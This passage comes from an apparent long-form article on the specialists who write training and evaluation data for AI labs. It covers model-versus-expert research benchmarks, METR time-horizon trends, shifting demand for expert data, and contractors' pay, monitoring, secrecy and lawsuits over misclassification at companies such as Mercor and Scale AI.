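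The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach the same score as the expert. If an expert uses 40 hours of computing and a model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 still had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123.

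The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. Recent models have therefore mainly become faster at reaching good results.

The experts were better at deciding whether a result meant anything. Those with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A specialist could easily turn this habit into a rubric criterion, such as "repeats the run before accepting a small gain", and a lab could train on it. The experts would then lose this advantage too, if the training worked.

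Originality didn't distinguish the models from the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it judged that none contained an invented component. It also put all the experts' submissions in the less original categories.

In another test, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, much as real research often lacks a reliable measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. But the drop suggests that models depend on a clear measure of success, which labs pay specialists to write. TasteVal also didn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and its tasks were deliberately easy to score.

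### Why the comparison is getting harder to make

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

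At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. The people whose work provides the comparison have to attempt tasks of the same length. At the hourly rate of $119 that Jaffe and Sherburn used for experts, one attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $3,200, and one at a 270-hour task costs about $32,000. A reliable average requires several people per task, and some attempts will fail.

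METR's older tasks had already become too easy to separate the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that some of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. Small technical choices also matter more when models fail so few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

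The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

These horizons also come from tidy tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do worse on messier work and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the gap from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact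 ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of model ability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But even a gap a quarter as large would leave specialists a lot of unfinished work to turn into tasks.

METR's newer tests include some of this harder-to-score work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at it too, although they did much worse at it than at coding.

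### When the missing information is what someone wants

A model can lack either knowledge or a decision about what people want. The lawyer in the warehouse case can teach it that operators usually accept a separate cap tied to their insurance. Once the model has learned this, the lab can stop paying for that knowledge. But only the vaccine maker can decide whether a lower storage fee is worth a greater risk of losing $2 million of stock. Another client with the same contract might choose differently, so the model can't determine the right choice from legal knowledge alone.

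This kind of human input stays useful as models get smarter, but labs may not need specialists to provide it. The model can ask the client, and users reveal what they want for free through their requests, corrections and complaints. Specialists remain useful for explaining the consequences, such as how often refrigeration fails or what an insurer will refuse to cover.

For matters of taste, someone also has to decide whose preferences count. Cowen worried on *Conversations with Tyler* about building the taste of the present into models, since many people think the best poetry is old and the best films date from the 1960s and 1970s. Labs could hire judges who lived through that period of film, but they can't hire Milton's contemporaries. Foody said there was no correct answer to whether a lab should follow a consensus or a few top experts. Foody expects models to eventually learn the taste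 of every era and work out which one suits each user. Labs would then need poets to represent many tastes, but the user would make the final choice.

Some choices affect people other than the user. When OpenAI decides how ChatGPT should respond to someone with delusions, it sets a policy for millions of conversations, and the clinicians it consulted often disagreed. A model might eventually predict each clinician's answer perfectly, but OpenAI would still have to choose between the answers and take responsibility for the choice. It might therefore keep consulting clinicians even if it had nothing more to learn from them, though this would be a much smaller job than writing thousands of training tasks.

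### Rising spending and the life of a single skill

Mercor's revenue shows that labs are spending more on specialist data, but demand for any one skill could still be short-lived. Suppose a lab works on 10 fields in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, and drops each field after a year. Its spending doubles each year, even though each specialist's work lasts only one.

Public evidence about how long individual skills stay useful is mostly anecdotal. xAI's switch from generalist tutors to specialists fits the idea that models first learn what most people know. The sudden end of Mercor's Meta project is weaker evidence, because projects also end when budgets or plans change. A clearer but small-scale example is Epoch AI's decision to drop basic chart-making from its test after models became good at it.

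Before the work disappears, it tends to get harder. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT, for example, had to get them past newer versions of the critic as the project went on. If a model solves a fraction a of a specialist's sound problems, the specialist has to write 1/(1 − a) problems, on average, to find one that it fails. That is two problems when the model solves half of them and 50 when it solves 98%, as GPT-6 Astra did by solving 49 of TheoPhysEval's 50 problems. If each of those problems took a physicist about a day to write, as one of them did, finding the one that the model failed took about 50 days of work.

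Failures are much easier to find in open-ended work. In October 2026, Epoch's staff would have rejected or sent back GPT-6 Astra's work on every task they gave it. A physicist who writes calculations may therefore run out of work long before someone who reviews research reports.

A set of professional tasks can lose much of its value for the best models in less than a year. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) came out in January, the top score was 24.0%. Mercor's leaderboard has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The scores may not be strictly comparable because Mercor revised the test in September, halving it to 240 tasks, but the revision made the tasks harder, so it can't easily explain the rise. As the old tasks became less useful, there was new work for anyone who could write harder ones.

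Repeat orders would be good evidence of lasting demand. If labs kept hiring storage-contract lawyers after their models had mastered simple contracts, and asked them for longer negotiations, that would show the field was useful for more than one round of training. The providers' case would also be stronger if labs trained copies of each new frontier model on either specialists' tasks or the same number of model-made tasks, and the specialists' tasks kept producing better results.

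The opposite view would gain support if a lab entered a new profession using only model-made tasks and did as well as one that had hired specialists, or if METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful. It would also gain support if experts took longer to find models' mistakes. In October 2025, Foody guessed that within two or three years Sunstein might need about a week to find a model's mistake on a legal question. Cowen thought models would become that hard to fault in only about six months.

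Job listings could help too, if someone counted them by speciality over several years and recorded how the requirements changed. But one listing can cover five people or five hundred, and providers advertise before they have work to offer. The monthly hours billed by specialists in each field would be a better measure, and providers already record these.

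## What changing demand means for the contractors

A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work writing rubrics for about a year. Late in 2025, he began struggling to find prompts that the models failed. They found the right papers even when he asked about obscure theories or Indigenous languages. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and now struggled to finish one. The others on the project had the same trouble, and the project ended. When he looked for another, he saw only requests for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and five months later he was still out of work.

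Josh Dzieza reported his case in March 2026 in an investigation for The Verge and *New York Magazine*, which also covers Katya, the contractor who wrote ideal answers and rubrics for an unnamed client. Longreads, which recommended the article, called the work it describes low-paying, precarious and exploitative. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the interviews can't show how common each problem is. But people who have managed projects at data companies described much the same pattern, and they had less reason to exaggerate it.

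### Why the work stops and starts

The interruptions come partly from the way labs buy data. A lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a provider to find chemists. The chemists work until they have produced a batch, and then the project pauses while the lab tests how the batch affected the model. The lab may then order more, ask for something slightly different, keep only the organic chemists, switch to another provider or stop. Testing a batch before buying more is sensible for the lab, but the chemists earn nothing from the project during the pause.

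A change in the instructions can also reduce pay. Suppose a provider prices a task on eight hours' work at $50 an hour, or $400. With a 33% margin, it charges the lab about $597. If new instructions stretch the task to ten hours, the specialist's pay rises to $500 and the provider's margin drops to 16%. Unless the lab agrees to pay more, the provider can restore its margin only by cutting pay to $40 an hour or by getting ten hours' work done in eight. According to Dzieza, providers do both. Nearly every worker he spoke to said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on.

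Katya went through most of this in a few months. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, when she was already counting on the money for an apartment deposit. A later project was almost the same, but she also had to find prompts that the model failed on. She had the same amount of time and was paid $8 an hour less.

Providers can impose such terms because so many other people are waiting for work. Contractors get no paid leave, overtime or unemployment benefits, so approving more of them than it needs costs a provider almost nothing. Katya's colleagues dropped whatever they were doing to claim new tasks before they ran out. In an exchange quoted in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), one worker asked how long the tasks would last, and another wondered whether it was safe to go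 to sleep. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

The wider job market adds to the surplus. In August 2025, Handshake found that job postings on its network had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Total applications therefore rose by only about 6%, so most of the extra competition came from the drop in postings.

The providers often get little warning themselves. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, describes how Google left Appen, an older data company. American raters on the project had organised and won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise was the reason. After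 losing the contract, Appen cut at least 100 of its own employees, and an unknown number of contractors lost work. Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors the month after Meta bought its stake and rival labs began to leave. Scale told SOMO there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected contributors' earnings or opportunities.

### What an advertised rate is worth

Hourly rates vary widely. The headline of the February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives gives a top rate of $1,000. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors sometimes earn hundreds of dollars an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms recruiting specialists at $100 or more. Mercor's 2026 listings for generalists, insurance specialists and technical reviewers ranged from $50 to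 $100, and the advert that first led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45. In 2025, thousands of people labelled Instagram videos for $21.

These are rates for hours that count as paid. What someone really earns also depends on the hours that don't:

earnings per hour worked = (hourly rate × paid hours) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Unpaid hours can come from applications, training, waiting for tasks, or work that takes longer than the provider allows. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose target for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, someone who still needed eight hours but was paid for only three and a half would earn $175, or about $22 an hour. Chris, a television producer, switched off the timer while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he went over the target. He had seen colleagues admit in Slack that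 a task had taken too long and be gone the next day.

In September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced a survey of 160 US data workers, carried out with the advocacy group TechEquity and accompanied by 15 interviews. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that two thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Counting three unpaid hours of waiting lowers that to $13.59 an hour, and counting eight lowers it to $11.76.

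The survey is better evidence about general raters than about Mercor's lawyers. The people quoted include one who rates search results for Google at Telus and another who evaluates AI writing at GlobalLogic, both outsourcing companies. A union that campaigns for such workers ran the survey, and the union's members and supporters may have been more likely to answer. The median wage is still plausible, since it is close to the $14.50 that Appen's raters had won.

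Contractors also risk having their work rejected. Silva writes that crowdwork platforms, which hand out small jobs to large numbers of people online, pay workers for a task only if the client approves it. If an hour-long task pays $30 and the client rejects one in ten, average pay falls to $27 an hour, not counting time spent waiting for tasks. A single rejection is less of a risk for people paid by the hour, but a provider can still deduct time or remove them from the project.

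A high rate for every hour worked doesn't guarantee a good income. The lawyers in the warehouse project would each earn $12,750 for working 15 hours a week for ten weeks at $85 an hour. If they got no other project that year, their contracting income would be well below the $22,620 a year that the union calculated for its median worker. The money would be a welcome extra for a lawyer with a practice, but someone who has lost a job would need it for living expenses, and it would cover a few months.

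### Musen and Nova

In 2025, Mercor's contractors on a project called Musen reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram. About 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, and they had heard it would last at least until the end of the year. On November 11, Mercor told them the project was over because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). It then offered them a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

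The offer promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours in return for lower pay. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova to earn the same. The higher limit could make up for the cut only if enough tasks were available and the contractor had time for the extra nine hours.

Five contractors from the project told Forbes they had been locked out of Slack. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, told Dzieza that by the time she joined Nova, Mercor had deleted nearly all the discussion channels and switched off direct messages, and there were no team leads to ask for help. She had signed up after losing 85% of her usual work in a year, which she blamed on generative AI.

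A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that information about the project was "inaccurate", without specifying what was wrong, and stressed that the work was temporary.

Tagging videos takes no rare knowledge, so these contractors were easy to replace. A provider would find it much harder to cut pay by 24% for a few cardiologists a lab urgently needs. But specialists aren't safe from cuts, as Katya's loss of $8 shows. A linguist or screenwriter may have years of training and still face thousands of qualified competitors.

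The new rate was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Dzieza quotes a supervisor who wrote in Slack that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could stay if they accepted $16. The legality of this depends on whether the workers are contractors or employees, which is at issue in several lawsuits.

### Monitoring and secrecy

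Mercor tracked Chris's time to the second with a program called Insightful. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, he had to confirm whether he had been working, and Mercor could dock his pay for time it classed as unproductive. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, objected that she couldn't charge for making a cup of coffee or stretching a sore back. Providers reply that they need the software to count hours accurately and catch people who use a chatbot to do the work. The concern about chatbots is legitimate because labs are paying for human expertise, but keystrokes are a poor measure of work that is largely reading and thinking.

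According to Law in Action, one of the lawsuits that followed the breach at Mercor also alleges that the company shared data from contractors' computers with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor disputes the claims.

Contractors learn very little about the clients. Projects have code names, and workers who find out which lab is behind one aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets workers describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a certain field to improve models for a leading lab. Some are so worried about breaking the rules that they make up their own names to replace the code names when they discuss projects online.

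The secrecy helps protect labs from their rivals, but it weakens contractors' bargaining position. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that people can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. A lawyer can't show a new provider a rubric that a major lab valued, or easily compare rates with someone on another project.

The lawyer also can't sell the rubric again, because the agreement gives Mercor the rights to it. If Mercor later sells it, the lawyer gets nothing unless the contract provides for payment. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested to Dzieza that workers may need something like a union that owns their data collectively, so that labs can't play them off against one another. Such a group would be hard to organise, because labs could often buy from people outside it. It might work best in a small profession,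 where outsiders can't supply the same knowledge.

### Who is happy with the arrangement

Some contractors do well. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month and a chemist who had also found jobs playing poker and singing for AI. Katya enjoyed her first project, which paid well and felt to her like a real job. People who joined Mercor when it was recruiting aggressively in 2025 said it treated them well at first, paying more than its competitors and providing human supervisors who answered questions. Even the union's report has a section on how much workers value flexible and accessible work. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Katie Williams, a video editor who had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months, joked about the prospect of training her replacement.

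How changing demand affects contractors depends largely on whether they have other income. The contractors in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in their spare hours. The last group can ignore a message at 7 p.m. or turn down a pay cut, but Mercor was Chris's only source of income. Because their circumstances differ, two contractors can give opposite but accurate accounts of the same project.

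Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her description of the contract is fair, but it doesn't answer people who accepted temporary work and objected to falling pay or to deadlines they could meet only by working for free. Mercor also tells contractors on its help pages that decisions to remove them from a project are conclusive, although they can ask the project lead for an explanation.

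Scale AI told SOMO that contributors on Remotasks, one of its platforms, choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards ensure they earn at least the local minimum wage. Surge's contractors sometimes don't learn that they have lost their jobs. They log in to its platform, Data Annotation Tech, and find no tasks. This is so familiar that they call it "the dash of death".

### Contractor or employee

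In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses. Contractors mostly have to rely on what their contract promises. The name on the contract doesn't settle which they are. For most working relationships, the state applies what lawyers call the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all three of these points:

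- The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an established independent business doing the same kind of work.

In the case of a graphic designer in California who makes slides for a simulated company, the provider would point out on the first point that she chooses her hours and can work for its competitors. She would reply that it sets her rate, times her work and can remove her without notice. On the second point, the provider might argue that its business is matching specialists with labs, and that the labs make the AI. But this is hard to maintain if the provider also designs the tasks, has reviewers correct them and sells the finished data. Having her own design clients might help the provider on the third point, but if it lost on any of the three, she would be an employee.

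The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued in December 2024. The complaint alleges that Scale promised $25–40 an hour, then reduced or refused pay when work went over its time limits, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). It also accuses Scale of taking screenshots of contributors' computers and moving contributors to worse-paid projects without notice, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval.

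The settlement covers people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. If there were 10,000 of them, they would get an average of $1,250 each before legal fees. The settlement helps them, but no judge has decided the main question of whether they were employees. Scale can also avoid changing its business elsewhere.

Workers have brought similar claims against Surge, but as of March 2026 Dzieza reported a settlement only in Scale's case. A dispute with Handshake involves an allegation that the company cut off access to its platform, which can leave a contractor with finished work and no clear way to claim payment for it.

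Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor over the preceding six months. The plaintiffs argue that Mercor's "extraordinary control" makes contractors employees. According to one suit, a man accepted a project and then discovered that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He risked losing his access if he gave up the project. Another suit followed in federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports the claim that Mercor wrongly treated more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Morse reported that Mercor wants to move this case to arbitration. If the judge agrees, the court may never rule on whether these people are employees.

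The US government has so far done little to settle the matter. The Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF. On the same day, Chloe Agape sued Scale over wages. Agape started as a contractor in November 2023 and was a full-time hourly worker by March 2024, so becoming an employee evidently doesn't prevent disputes over pay.

State law also has limited power over online work, because a provider facing stricter rules in California can recruit elsewhere. It would have more trouble finding specialists in Californian law elsewhere than people to tag videos. Glenn Danas, whose law firm is suing Mercor, compared data workers with Uber drivers, who must be in a city to work there and can press it for better rules. Silva notes that the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, is developing a binding standard for work on digital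 platforms, which could set minimum requirements in the countries that adopt it.

### Whether the conditions affect the data

Haste probably causes some mistakes. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with time targets said the targets were often too short to do a task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These are workers' own judgements, mostly about less specialised work, and the survey didn't compare them with error rates.

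Dzieza reports that after the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write prompts that a model would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written and had it make the text sound more human. The tight deadline had led her to do what the monitoring was meant to prevent. A provider can damage its own product by trying to save a few hours, though one case can't show how often this happens.

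Frequent staff changes could also do harm. Contractors learn a project's standards through corrections, and a provider that replaces them has to teach those standards to the newcomers. Several of Dzieza's interviewees complained that inexperienced managers gave contradictory instructions. When Chris's colleagues asked for guidance, they might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use their judgement. If two lawyers guess differently about what a rubric should reward, the model is trained on conflicting feedback even though both lawyers are competent. Reviewers can catch some of these differences if they have clearer instructions than the writers did.

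A provider could measure the effect by randomly giving some specialists eight hours for a task and others five, then having independent experts mark the results without knowing how long each specialist had. It could compare long-serving contractors with replacements in the same way. This would also show whether the extra hours were worth paying for, since the lab might accept a slightly worse rubric at a much lower price.

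Poor conditions don't make the data useless, since labs have kept increasing their orders. Two months after closing Musen, Mercor published the experiment in which 874 specialist tasks nearly doubled a model's pass rate. Mercor hasn't said how it treated the people who wrote those tasks, so the result can't show whether better conditions would have produced a larger gain.
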